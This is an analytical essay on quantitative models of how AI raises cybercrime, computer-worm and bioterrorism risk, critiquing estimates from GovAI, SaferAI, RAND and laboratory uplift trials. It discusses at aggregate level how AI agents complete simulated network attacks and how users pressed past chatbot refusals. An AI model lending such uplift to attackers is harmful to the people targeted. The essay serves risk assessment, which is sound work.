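Averaging over the tiers would overstate the damage AI adds. Across all ten rows, the average successful attack without AI does about $47,700 of damage, and AI adds 2.36 million successes. Multiplying the two gives $113 billion, which is 66% too high because nearly all the extra successes are low-damage AT1 attacks. These extra attacks also lower the average damage per success to $44,200, although no kind of attack has become less damaging. This is a composition effect, like the falling success rates at the later steps of an attack chain.

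### More harm and a lower success rate

Anterola and colleagues define P<sub>AI</sub> as the success rate of the added attempts, "not the population success rate across all attackers". The difference is clearest in the fourth tier, which covers attacks that use unknown software flaws. Without AI, 2,500 attempts at a success rate of 0.20 produce 500 successes. AI adds 125 attempts at a rate of 0.01, which produce 1.25 more successes and about $0.06 billion of damage. The total is then 501.25 successes in 2,625 attempts, so the average success rate falls from 0.20 to 0.191. Anterola and colleagues attribute this to AI drawing less skilled people into elite attacks, where most of them fail.

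A modeller who entered the new average of 0.191 but left the number of attempts at 2,500 would wrongly conclude that AI reduces harm by $1.1 billion. The average gives the right answer only when multiplied by all 2,625 attempts. A company that judged its defences by the share of attacks that fail could make the same mistake, because it would see an improvement while its losses rose.

Applying the rate of 0.01 to everyone would be worse, because harm from this kind of attack would appear to fall from $25 billion to $1.3 billion. If a modeller did this for all four rows in the top two tiers, AI would seem to prevent $84.5 billion of the $90 billion of baseline harm in those rows.

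### What existing attackers could add

The fifth equation in the paper is more general than the formula behind the table. It subtracts total harm without AI from total harm with AI, so it also counts any gains by people who were already attacking. If damage per success stays the same, the difference has two parts:

$$\Delta H = h\,\big[\,qN_0 \times P_{\text{AI}} \;+\; N_0 \times (P_{\text{existing}} - P_0)\,\big]$$

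Here P<sub>0</sub> is the success rate without AI and P<sub>existing</sub> is the rate that existing attackers reach with AI. The table includes only the first part. Anterola and colleagues write that their estimate already includes a gain in success rates in the three lower tiers, but the gain applies only to the added attempts. If those attempts had succeeded at the old rates, the total would be $12.4 billion lower.

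Ransomware against large firms shows how much the second part could matter. This calculation uses the paper's inputs but assumes that existing attackers reach the same success rate as the added attempts, which Anterola and colleagues do not assume.

| Source of added harm | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts (the published figure) | 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million | $12bn |
| Existing attempts that now succeed more often | 50,000 × (0.60 − 0.50) × $4 million | $20bn |
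| Both, as in the fifth equation | | $32bn |

Under the same assumption, existing attackers would add $24 billion in the first tier, $42.5 billion in the second and $30 billion in the third. This additional $96.5 billion would raise the published figure from $67.9 billion to $164.4 billion.

The assumption seems plausible where an AI agent does most of the work, since an established gang can use the same agent as a newcomer and probably has more experience making money from access. It is less plausible where criminals are slow to change methods that already work. The extra harm is proportional to the share of existing attempts that improve, so if only a tenth improved this much, they would add $9.65 billion.

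Existing attackers also gain nothing from an AI system that is worse than they are. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs on the same simulated network, so a gang that already succeeds half the time would have no reason to use it. Applying that 0.20 success rate to the added third-tier attempts lowers the published total to about $55.9 billion. But an agent that always succeeded would let existing third-tier attackers cause another $150 billion of damage, compared with $30 billion from the extra attempts. The published method therefore leaves out more damage as AI improves. Newer models have already succeeded in nearly every run on a harder network, though it had no active defenders.

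The omission could change a decision. GovAI, the research organisation that published the $500 billion estimate, says in its summary *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* that a 20% increase would cross commonly cited damage thresholds. The published $67.9 billion is a 13.6% increase, while $164.4 billion is 33%.

### Easier attacks attract more people

Anterola and colleagues set the number of extra attempts separately from the success rate. When they replace Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, the third-tier success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.20, but the extra attempts stay at 10% of the baseline. Fewer people would probably try if they were less likely to succeed.

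In an invented example, 1,000 people would each gain $10,000 from a successful attack. Their costs of trying, including a dollar value for effort and the risk of prison, are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. Each person tries if the expected gain exceeds their cost. With a 10% chance of success, the expected gain is $1,000, so 100 people try and ten succeed. With a 20% chance, 200 people try and 40 succeed, so doubling the chance of success quadruples the number of successful attacks.

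If extra attempts in the third tier rose in proportion to the success rate in this way, GPT-5.5 would add $2 billion of harm there instead of $6 billion. An agent that always succeeded would add $50 billion instead of $30 billion.

SaferAI does not model this link either. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure the covariance between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although they expect more people to try as the chance rises. They ask experts to consider whether AI will entice less sophisticated attackers, so an expert's average for the number of attackers can include newcomers. But the simulation draws the two quantities separately from that expert's ranges, so it can combine a very easy attack with very few attackers.

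As with the steps of an attack chain, multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate leaves out the covariance between them. Whether the resulting estimate is too high or too low depends on why the number of attempts is uncertain, as two invented cases show. In each, the modeller thinks two situations are equally likely.

| What the modeller is unsure about | Possible situations | Product of averages | True expected successes |
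|---|---|---|---|
| How easy the attack is | 100 attempts at 10%, or 500 at 50% | 300 × 30% = 90 | 130 |
| Whether novices join in | 100 attempts at 50%, or the same 100 plus 900 at 1% | 550 × 28% = 154 | 54.5 |

In the first case, more people try because the attack is easier, so the product is too low. In the second, the newcomers lower the average success rate, so the product is nearly three times too high. A modeller who knows only that the two quantities are linked cannot tell which way to correct the estimate.

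The size of the response is also in dispute. *Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026) argues that skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks and that AI is removing it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI could also make attacks harder to trace, so more people would be willing to risk them. Neither claim is supported by a measurement of how many people would start. SaferAI's simulated experts expected other limits to remain, including the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure. Attempts per attacker did not contribute most to the change in risk in any of the nine scenarios.

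Some of SaferAI's human experts thought that newcomers to ransomware could start without joining an established operation, especially where law enforcement is weak. Others doubted this, because a ransomware group needs a name that victims recognise as a credible threat. Another possibility was that existing criminals would switch to ransomware from other kinds of attack.

If attackers switch from one kind of attack to another, the damage they would have done with the first kind should be subtracted from the total. On the paper's inputs, an added fourth-tier attempt using an unknown software flaw does $0.5 million of expected damage (0.01 × $50 million), while an attempt at ransomware against a large firm does $2 million even without AI. If all 125 added attempts replaced ransomware attempts one for one, damage would fall by about $0.19 billion instead of rising by $0.06 billion.

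Estimating extra attempts as a percentage of existing ones also fails for attacks that nobody yet makes. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs who target a uranium processing plant. Any percentage of a zero baseline is zero, so the modeller would have to estimate the number of new attackers directly. Anterola and colleagues raise a similar problem with autonomous agents. If one person could launch thousands of attacks at machine speed, the number of attempts might depend more on the AI system than on how many people wanted to attack.

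### Access controls and the mix of attackers

The $67.9 billion figure is for an AI system that anyone can use. For other ways of releasing it, Anterola and colleagues multiply each tier's added harm by an *exposure factor*, which is 1 for public access. Publishing the model for anyone to download and modify doubles the harm in every tier. Under "trusted access", where the developer checks users' identities and monitors what they do, the factor depends strongly on the attacker.

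| Tier | Added harm with public access | Exposure factor for trusted access | Added harm with trusted access | Share of harm, public | Share of harm, trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | $26.4bn | 0.001 | $26m | 39% | 8% |
| AT2 | $23.25bn | 0.005 | $116m | 34% | 37% |
| AT3 | $18bn | 0.009 | $162m | 27% | 51% |
| AT4 | $0.24bn | 0.045 | $11m | 0.3% | 3% |
| AT5 | $0.01bn | 0.09 | $1m | 0.01% | 0.3% |
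| All | $67.9bn | | $316m | | |

The factor is 90 times higher for the top tier than for the bottom one because Anterola and colleagues assume that low-skilled attackers rarely pass identity checks, while states can pose as legitimate customers. Trusted access therefore changes the mix of attackers as well as the amount of harm, and the third tier's share of that harm rises from about a quarter to half.

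Applying the simple average of the five factors, 0.03, to all attackers would leave about $2 billion of added harm, while the tier-by-tier total is $0.32 billion. Anterola and colleagues compare the results with a reference level of $1 billion a year, so the simple average would wrongly put trusted access above that level. Counting blocked attempts would instead understate the remaining harm. A developer who stopped every first-tier attacker and nobody else would prevent 98% of the extra attempts but leave 61% of the harm.

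Weighting each factor by its tier's added harm gives 0.0047, which reproduces the correct total. (The earlier rule of averaging uplift ratios with weights based on baseline successes works for the same reason.) But this average is valid only for the present mix of harm across tiers. If a more capable model added another $10 billion of fifth-tier harm under public access, trusted access would let through 9% of that, or $0.9 billion, raising the total to $1.2 billion. A regulator who still used 0.0047 would estimate the total at $0.36 billion.

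Counting existing attackers also brings the total for trusted access closer to the limit. Including the extra $96.5 billion from the three lower tiers raises that total from $0.32 billion to $0.82 billion.

Other safeguards may affect the tiers differently. For public access with safety filters, Anterola and colleagues set the factor at 0.60 for the first tier and 0.45 for the fifth, so in their model filters hinder states more than amateurs. This is debatable because skilled attackers may be better at getting past filters. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor to their own models for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI system. They would need a separate value for each scenario, because the scenarios involve different tiers.

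### Rows fitted to a total

Anterola and colleagues say that they fitted the ten rows to the $500 billion total, so the rows are not independent evidence. Raising the baseline harm in one row means lowering it in another, which can considerably change the total added harm. For each dollar of baseline harm, AI adds 24 cents in the phishing row but only 0.04 cents in the critical infrastructure row. Moving $50 billion of baseline harm from phishing to critical infrastructure would therefore cut the added harm from $67.9 billion to about $56 billion.

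The total is uncertain too, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added harm scales with the total, from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, so it stays at 13.6% of the baseline. Varying the total therefore does not measure the uncertainty in AI's proportional effect, which depends on the guesses for extra attempts and success rates. Anterola and colleagues have not yet run a Monte Carlo simulation over those guesses. According to GovAI, about $100 billion of the $500 billion is also defence spending, which does not rise automatically with each successful attack, although the formula implies that it does.

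The model leaves out AI's benefits to defenders, which Anterola and colleagues expect to be greatest against the common attacks of the first two tiers. Even if defensive AI cancelled all the added harm in those tiers, $18.25 billion would remain in the other three. They therefore make a strong claim only about public access, where the added harm exceeds $1 billion a year across the whole baseline range. They treat the result for trusted access as provisional. Counting existing attackers supports that caution, because it raises the harm added by trusted access at the top of the baseline range from the published $0.63 billion to $1.6 billion.

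The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to property damage from a single incident, whereas the model adds up the damage from a year of mostly small incidents. If every successful attack caused exactly the average damage for its row, only fifth-tier attacks would reach $1 billion each. The table shows 7.2 of these succeeding every year without AI, which seems far too many, and AI adds about one every 380 years. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and do not claim that any single AI-enabled attack would reach the legal threshold. Their proposed trigger for stronger safeguards is whether a model can complete the whole attack on the simulated network, which does not depend on the dollar estimates.

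## GovAI's bioterrorism and computer worm models: counting people who are both able and willing

For attacks that hardly anyone has tried, a modeller has to count the people who are both able and willing to carry them out. Multiplying the share of people who are able by the share who are willing works only if able people are as willing as everyone else.

In an invented example, 1% of a million people are able to carry out an attack and one in 100,000 is willing. If ability and willingness are unrelated, an average of 0.1 people are both able and willing. If AI then makes another 100,000 people able, and they are as likely to be willing as anyone else, that average rises by 1.0.

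| Willingness of people already able | Dangerous people without AI | Dangerous people with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times rarer than average | 0.01 | 1.01 | 101 times |
| Average | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 times |
| Ten times commoner than average | 1 | 2 | 2 times |

AI adds one dangerous person in every row, but the ratio ranges from 2 to 101. If a is 1 for an able person and 0 for anyone else, w does the same for willingness, and N is the number of people, then

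$$\text{able and willing} = N\big(\bar a\,\bar w + \mathrm{Cov}(a,w)\big)$$

Multiplying the share of people who are able by the share who are willing leaves out the covariance between ability and willingness, just as multiplying average success rates does for the steps of an attack chain. This covariance could be positive or negative. Experts may be more willing because they know the attack is possible and expect to succeed, or less willing because they have careers to lose.

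### Three groups of potential bioterrorists

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, estimates the risk that a "lone wolf" deliberately causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. In the main scenario, Righetti assumes that there are no safeguards and that a trial has found a large effect from AI on STEM graduates (people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics). AI raises the share of these graduates who can complete a demanding laboratory task within three months by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack.

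The model adds up the risk from three groups g:

$$\text{expected deaths per year} = \sum_g A_g \times L_g \times O_g \times R_g \times E \times D$$

A is the number of people in the group with enough money to try. L is the share who could do the laboratory work, and O is the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles such as the police. R is the chance that such a person spends at least a month on an attempt in a given year. E is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, about 20%, and D is the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million.

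| Group | People (A) | Laboratory success (L), without and with AI | Practical success (O) | Would try, per million a year (R), without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 67% | 0.3, 0.3 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 26% | 0.03, 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 26% | 0.01, 0.02 |

(The report's results tables label O as the share who would be stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who get through.)

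Righetti estimates that AI would increase the number of able people from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%). Annual deaths would rise from 2,000 (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (roughly 1,000 to 305,000). Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion.

The number of able people therefore rises more than tenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Multiplying the inputs in the table shows why, although the resulting totals differ slightly from those in Righetti's simulation.

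| Group | Able people without AI | Able people with AI | Attacks a year without AI | Attacks a year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 20,100 | 40,200 | 0.0060 | 0.0121 |
| STEM graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0343 |
| Others | 52,000 | 520,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0104 |
| All | 124,100 | 1,132,200 | 0.0081 | 0.0568 |

Without AI, biology PhDs are 16% of the able people but account for 74% of the expected attacks, because Righetti assumes they are ten times as willing as STEM graduates. Most of the people AI makes able come from the less willing groups. A modeller who applied the average willingness of all 220 million people to everyone able would get a baseline more than five times too low, and an uplift of 18 times instead of seven.

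Some of the sevenfold increase comes from greater willingness. Righetti doubles the willingness of people without PhDs, assuming that more of them would try if AI made success more likely. Without that doubling, the increase would be 4.2-fold.

### What the ranges represent

The share of STEM graduates who could do the laboratory work describes variability among them, but its value is uncertain, and Righetti's range runs from 0.1% to 4%. People also differ in whether they would ever attempt mass murder, and nobody knows how many would. The range for each group's willingness extends at least several-fold in both directions.

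Righetti keeps the two apart by giving each group its own shares and each share its own range. The separation is lost in the last two inputs. The 20% chance of an epidemic is a rounded product of three judgements: a 40% chance that any known design would work, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that does, and an 80% chance that the disease then spreads. Whether a working design exists is a fact that all attackers share, the choice differs between attackers, and the spread is partly luck. (The shared fact hardly affects the chance of at least one epidemic in a single year, when even one attack is unlikely, but it would over a century.)

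The number of deaths varies from one epidemic to another, and Righetti bases the range of 100,000 to 10 million largely on natural epidemics. The simulation samples this number along with all the uncertain inputs. The final range of 146 to 35,000 deaths a year therefore reflects both uncertainty about the average and variation in how deadly epidemics are.

Righetti calls the headline figures expected deaths, but they are medians from the simulation. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths already gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, not the headline 2,000. If the results follow a lognormal distribution with the published 5th and 95th percentiles, the mean is about 9,000. The extra deaths from AI would rise by a similar factor, so the published 12,000 is probably a considerable underestimate on the model's own assumptions.

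### Few cases to learn from

The estimates of intent are based on very few cases. Righetti uses a database that contains, over 30 years, about two STEM graduates who might have tried to cause an epidemic if they could, which implies 0.01 attempts per million people a year. A comparison with plots to assassinate US presidents gives 0.1, and Righetti settles on 0.03. Even if the records were perfect, two cases would be compatible with a true average of anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 per 30 years. The records are also incomplete. For one poison, some experts told Righetti that the true number of people in the US with such intentions was more than 30 times the number of public incidents.

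Righetti responds by combining several kinds of evidence, giving wide ranges and asking others to check them. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The median expert thought AI would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.2% to 0.6%. The reviewers had seen Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement on the rough size of the risk is not independent confirmation.

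This problem affects the relative uplift less than the absolute risk. If all three willingness rates are wrong by the same factor, the increase is still sevenfold. But the increase depends heavily on how willing PhDs are compared with everyone else. Righetti's range for PhDs is 0.03 to 3 per million, and with the other inputs held fixed, the low end gives a 17-fold increase and the high end a 2.7-fold increase. Participants in the survey for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* thought PhDs were orders of magnitude more willing than other people, which would favour the smaller increase. Righetti gives these answers less weight because some seemed unreasonably high.

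### Able in a trial and able in practice

A person who succeeds in a well-equipped laboratory, with no police to avoid, might fail in a real attack. Righetti accounts for this with the practical success rate O, which applies only to people who have already succeeded in the laboratory. These people are probably more capable than average, so Righetti starts from an estimate of about 20% for novices in general and adjusts it upwards. The text gives the adjusted figure as 50%, but the detailed tables use 26%. With 50%, AI would increase the risk almost tenfold instead of sevenfold.

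Righetti leaves this rate unchanged in the AI scenario, on the assumption that two effects roughly cancel. AI would help people with practical obstacles, but it would also let less exceptional people get that far. The second effect is the same composition effect that lowers success rates at the later steps of an attack chain.

The model's treatment of patience is less careful. L is supposed to reflect how long people would really persist. Righetti estimates that of those who spend a month on an attempt, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. In the survey's median answers, 63% of graduates' successes without AI come from the few who work for at least a year. But the AI scenario adds to L the full 10-point gain from a trial in which everyone has three months.

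If only the 32% who would last three months gained those 10 points, L would rise to 4.2% rather than 11%, and the overall risk would increase 4.4-fold. The true figure could be higher, since people who persist longer might gain more and AI might stop others from giving up. Laboratory trials of novices can reduce uncertainty about skill, but they do not show how long a real attacker would keep going.

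### Worms: able states and willing hackers

Computer worms provide more evidence about intent, because launching one used to be easy. A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself from one computer to another. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, count 13 major worms from 1999 to 2004, many of them probably the work of individual hackers. After security improved, only four more appeared by 2023. The two most recent, WannaCry from North Korea and NotPetya from Russia, both in 2017, caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion in damage. Most of the early worms did not destroy data, so they are imperfect evidence of willingness to launch one that does.

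Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes based on RAND's OC1 to OC5 categories. For each class, they estimate the probability that its members are able to build a destructive worm and the probability that at least one member would be willing to launch it. Ability requires both finding and exploiting a suitable software flaw and building the rest of the worm. The figures below are their median estimates, assuming no further AI progress.

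| Class | Number of actors | Able | At least one willing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million | About 0% | 99% | About 0% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 10,000–100,000 | 0.008% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Teams of about ten | 100–1,000 | 2% | 4% | 0.08% |
| Capable states | 10–50 | 33% | 4% | 1.3% |
| Leading states | About 5 | 95% | 3% | 2.9% |

If p<sub>i</sub> is the product for class i, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

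$$P = 1-\prod_i (1-p_i)$$

This comes to about 4.2% with these medians, nearly all of it from states. Halstead and Righetti put the damage from one attack at between $1 billion and $150 billion, and multiply it by P to get the expected damage from the year's first major worm. They leave out later attacks because the first might lead to better defences or inspire imitators.

In Halstead and Righetti's AI scenario, a study finds that a quarter of professional hackers working alone can develop the powerful exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) that such worms need. These hackers probably gain the most, since many are willing but almost none are able today. Leading states gain little because they can already do it. Halstead and Righetti conclude that expected damage from the first worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They also asked survey participants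 for the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. The median expert's answer rose 3.5-fold to 41%, and the median superforecaster's rose threefold to 15%.

The participants disagreed about who would be responsible. For teams of about ten, Halstead and Righetti put the chance that at least one is willing at 4%. The median expert said 60% and the median superforecaster 90%, though only four experts answered that part of the survey.

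### A quarter of hackers, or a 25% chance of all of them

For simplicity, Halstead and Righetti assume that everyone in a class is equally capable. A 33% ability estimate for capable states therefore expresses uncertainty, as a 33% chance that all of them can build the worm. In the AI scenario, however, a quarter of hackers become able to build it, which is variability within the class.

The two meanings lead to different results when several people are willing. Suppose, as an invented example, that exactly ten professional hackers would launch a worm if they could. AI lets a quarter of the class develop the exploit, and Halstead and Righetti estimate that such hackers have an 8% chance of being able to build the rest, so the figure for doing both is 2%. If this is the chance that the whole class is able, the chance of an attack from this class is also 2%. If it is the share of hackers who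 are able, the chance that at least one of the ten is able, and so attacks, is 18%. With the other classes unchanged, the total rises from 4.2% to about 6% in the first case and 22% in the second.

In both cases, the 8% may be too low once AI is available, because a system that can develop exploits could probably help with the rest of the worm. The exploit was not the only obstacle in 2017, though. After someone leaked powerful exploits from the US National Security Agency, North Korea and Russia used them in worms within months, but no hobbyist or professional hacker working alone launched a major worm. Halstead and Righetti note that such hackers had only about three months before updates closed the flaws.

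The class figures also don't show how likely each actor is to be willing. For a 99% chance that at least one of a million hobbyists is willing, there need to be only 4.6 willing people on average, or one in 217,000. A 3% chance that at least one of five leading states is willing implies about 0.6% for each state. So although a more skilled class is less likely to contain a willing actor, each actor in it is more likely to be willing. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that a separate input for the number of actors might have been better.

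The scenario may not be far off. The median expert in the survey expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative. They find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos Preview, without safeguards, would meet their definition.

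### Groups can recruit the skill they lack

The worm model counts a state or a criminal team as one actor, although either may contain thousands of people. Righetti's bioterrorism model counts individuals, but its definition of a lone wolf includes groups of up to five. The choice of unit matters because one able member may be enough for a difficult task, which makes a group's ability closer to its best member's than to its average member's.

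In Righetti's figures, AI raises a lone STEM graduate's chance of being able to do the laboratory work from 1% to 11%, an uplift of 11 times. If members' abilities are independent, a group of four graduates and one biology PhD has a 23% chance of including someone able to do it without AI and a 62% chance with AI, an uplift of 2.7 times. AI helps the group less because recruiting had already supplied much of the skill that a lone graduate lacks.

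Groups can also combine different skills. Suppose an attack needs two unrelated skills, and each willing person has a 10% chance of having each one. Among 1,000 willing people acting alone, about ten have both. If they form 200 random groups of five, about 34 groups have both. If AI raises the chance of having one of the skills to 50%, the number of individuals with both rises fivefold to 50, while the number of groups with both rises 2.4-fold to 79. A model that treated group members as separate individuals would underestimate the baseline and overestimate AI's proportional effect.

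Recruits must be willing as well as skilled, though, and willing experts are extremely rare. Righetti's figures imply 0.045 willing biology PhDs in the world in a given year, so most groups would have to persuade an expert who was not already willing. Groups are also easier to catch. In research Righetti cites, terrorists acting alone were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, compared with 370 days for groups. AI could therefore matter most to people who cannot recruit an expert or are afraid to try.

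Groups with money and members can also fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent an estimated $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, but several of its attempts to make biological weapons failed before it turned to nerve gas.

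## Uplift trials with novices and experts

Righetti's bioterrorism model assumes a hypothetical trial in which AI raises the share of graduates who can do the laboratory work by 10 percentage points. Researchers have run real trials in biology and cybersecurity, in which they give AI to some participants and not to others, usually at random, and compare the two groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the common label "uplift study" because the label doesn't specify the *estimand*, the exact quantity the researchers want to estimate. For most of these trials, the estimand is an average over the participants, but a risk model also needs an estimate of how much people differ.

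### Hackers with and without chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test how much AI helps people with limited hacking skills. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a trial in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading AI models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest had no AI. Some participants were novices and others were "technical", meaning they were fairly skilled with computers and some had a background in security.

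The challenges included three complete attack chains. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by an estimated 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder two, with or without AI. Most of the estimated effects, including the 18-point and 5-point increases, were too small for a trial of this size to distinguish from chance.

Novices gained the most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. If they are right, this counts against the assumption in Clymer and colleagues' safety case that an AI assistant does not change how long attackers persist.

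The results apply to AI with its safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The results also apply to people who used a chatbot and did the hacking themselves. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, using Anthropic models available in April 2026 and instructions that contained no real security knowledge. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had eight hours. The difference between 18 points and 5 is therefore weak evidence about attackers who let an agent do the work.

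### Comparing only the people who finish

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant either. A more basic problem is that AI can change who finishes. Although randomisation makes the groups with and without AI alike at the start, the people who finish with AI may differ from those who finish without it.

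In an invented example, 100 people try a challenge without AI and 100 similar people try it with AI. Everyone has eight hours.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 strong people | Finish in 2 hours | Finish in 1 hour |
| 30 weaker people | Do not finish | Finish in 6 hours |
| 50 others | Do not finish | Do not finish |
| Average time of finishers | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Average time, counting non-finishers as 8 hours | 6.8 hours | 6 hours |

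Comparing average completion times only among people who finish can make AI seem to halve their speed, even when it slowed nobody down. The same error can also exaggerate AI's benefit. Suppose 20 stronger participants take four hours with or without AI, while 30 weaker ones finish in an hour with AI and don't finish without it. The finishers' average falls from 4 hours to 2.2, but AI hasn't sped up anyone who would have finished without it.

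On the easiest chain, completion rose more among RAND's novices than among its technical participants, so AI probably changed the mix of people who finished more in the novice group. That alone could produce a gap between 2.2 and 1.4, or make a larger gap look smaller.

Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping everyone in the analysis, as in the last row of the table. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average, in an analysis that included people who never succeeded. Hong and colleagues also counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, unless they had already succeeded at a task.

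### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues' trial is the largest of its kind. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Their five tasks together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

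The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Other outcomes favoured AI slightly. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and a larger share reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The difference in growing cells was not statistically significant in the whole sample, but it was among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% compared with 62.5%). AI could affect who keeps attending, so this last comparison has a milder version of the problem with comparing finishers.

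The trial was too small because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Earlier laboratory trials were much smaller. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot with eight people, in which everyone did well and AI made no visible difference. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one with ten novices. If researchers split ten people evenly into two groups, the result must be as extreme as four successes against none to be statistically significant on a standard test.

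AI helps novices far more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. This fits with how AI models perform when tested on their own. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in the virologists' own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues' trial did not test the physical steps of an attack, so it does not support using the fourfold figure to model them.

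### An interval around an average

In Hong and colleagues' trial, AI raised success at growing cells by about 14 percentage points. A standard calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 29 points. This interval measures uncertainty about the average effect among people like the participants, not the range of effects on individuals. With 100 times as many participants and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 12 and 15 points, but the participants would differ from each other as much as before.

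A risk model can understate uncertainty if it treats the interval for the average effect as a range of effects across attackers. Suppose a modeller wants the expected number of extra successes at this task among 1,000 novices. The trial supports a range from −17 to 288, because the unknown average applies to all of them at once. If the modeller instead draws a separate effect from the interval for each novice, the high and low draws cancel out, and the simulation gives a much narrower range of 131 to 141 extra successes without any new evidence.

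Hong and colleagues' most quoted estimate is that AI makes success at a "typical" task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It comes from a statistical model that combines all five tasks and allows separately for differences in participants' skill. Because they produced the estimate by simulating new participants and new tasks, the interval probably includes some real variation between tasks as well as uncertainty about the average effect. It does not show how much the effect varies from one attacker to another.

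The average also depends on the comparison group. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either Beam, a new AI model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. Those with Beam scored lower, though the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison helps assess whether Beam adds to the risk from models people already have, but not how much either model helps beyond an internet search. The analysis excludes one participant who did not finish, which could matter in such a small sample.

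### How many people AI helps

Even a perfectly precise average doesn't determine how many people AI helps. Suppose an enormous trial finds that 10% of people succeed without AI and 15% with it. AI helps 5% of people if it hinders nobody, but it must help more than 5% if it also causes some people to fail who would have succeeded without it.

The table shows three ways in which 100 people could produce these rates.

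| | Succeed either way | Succeed only with AI | Succeed only without AI | Fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hinders nobody | 10 | 5 | 0 | 85 |
| The two outcomes are unrelated | 1.5 | 13.5 | 8.5 | 76.5 |
| AI hinders everyone who could succeed alone | 0 | 15 | 10 | 75 |

In general, if p is the success rate without AI and q the rate with it, the share helped must satisfy

$$\max(0,\; q-p)\;\le\;\text{share helped}\;\le\;\min(q,\; 1-p)$$

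Here the limits are 5% and 15%. A larger trial would not narrow them, because nobody can observe how a participant who had AI would have done without it, or the reverse. (If luck affects the outcome, the limits apply to attempts instead of people.) In Hong and colleagues' trial, the observed rates for growing cells are consistent with AI having helped anywhere from 14% to 45% of people and hindered up to 31%.

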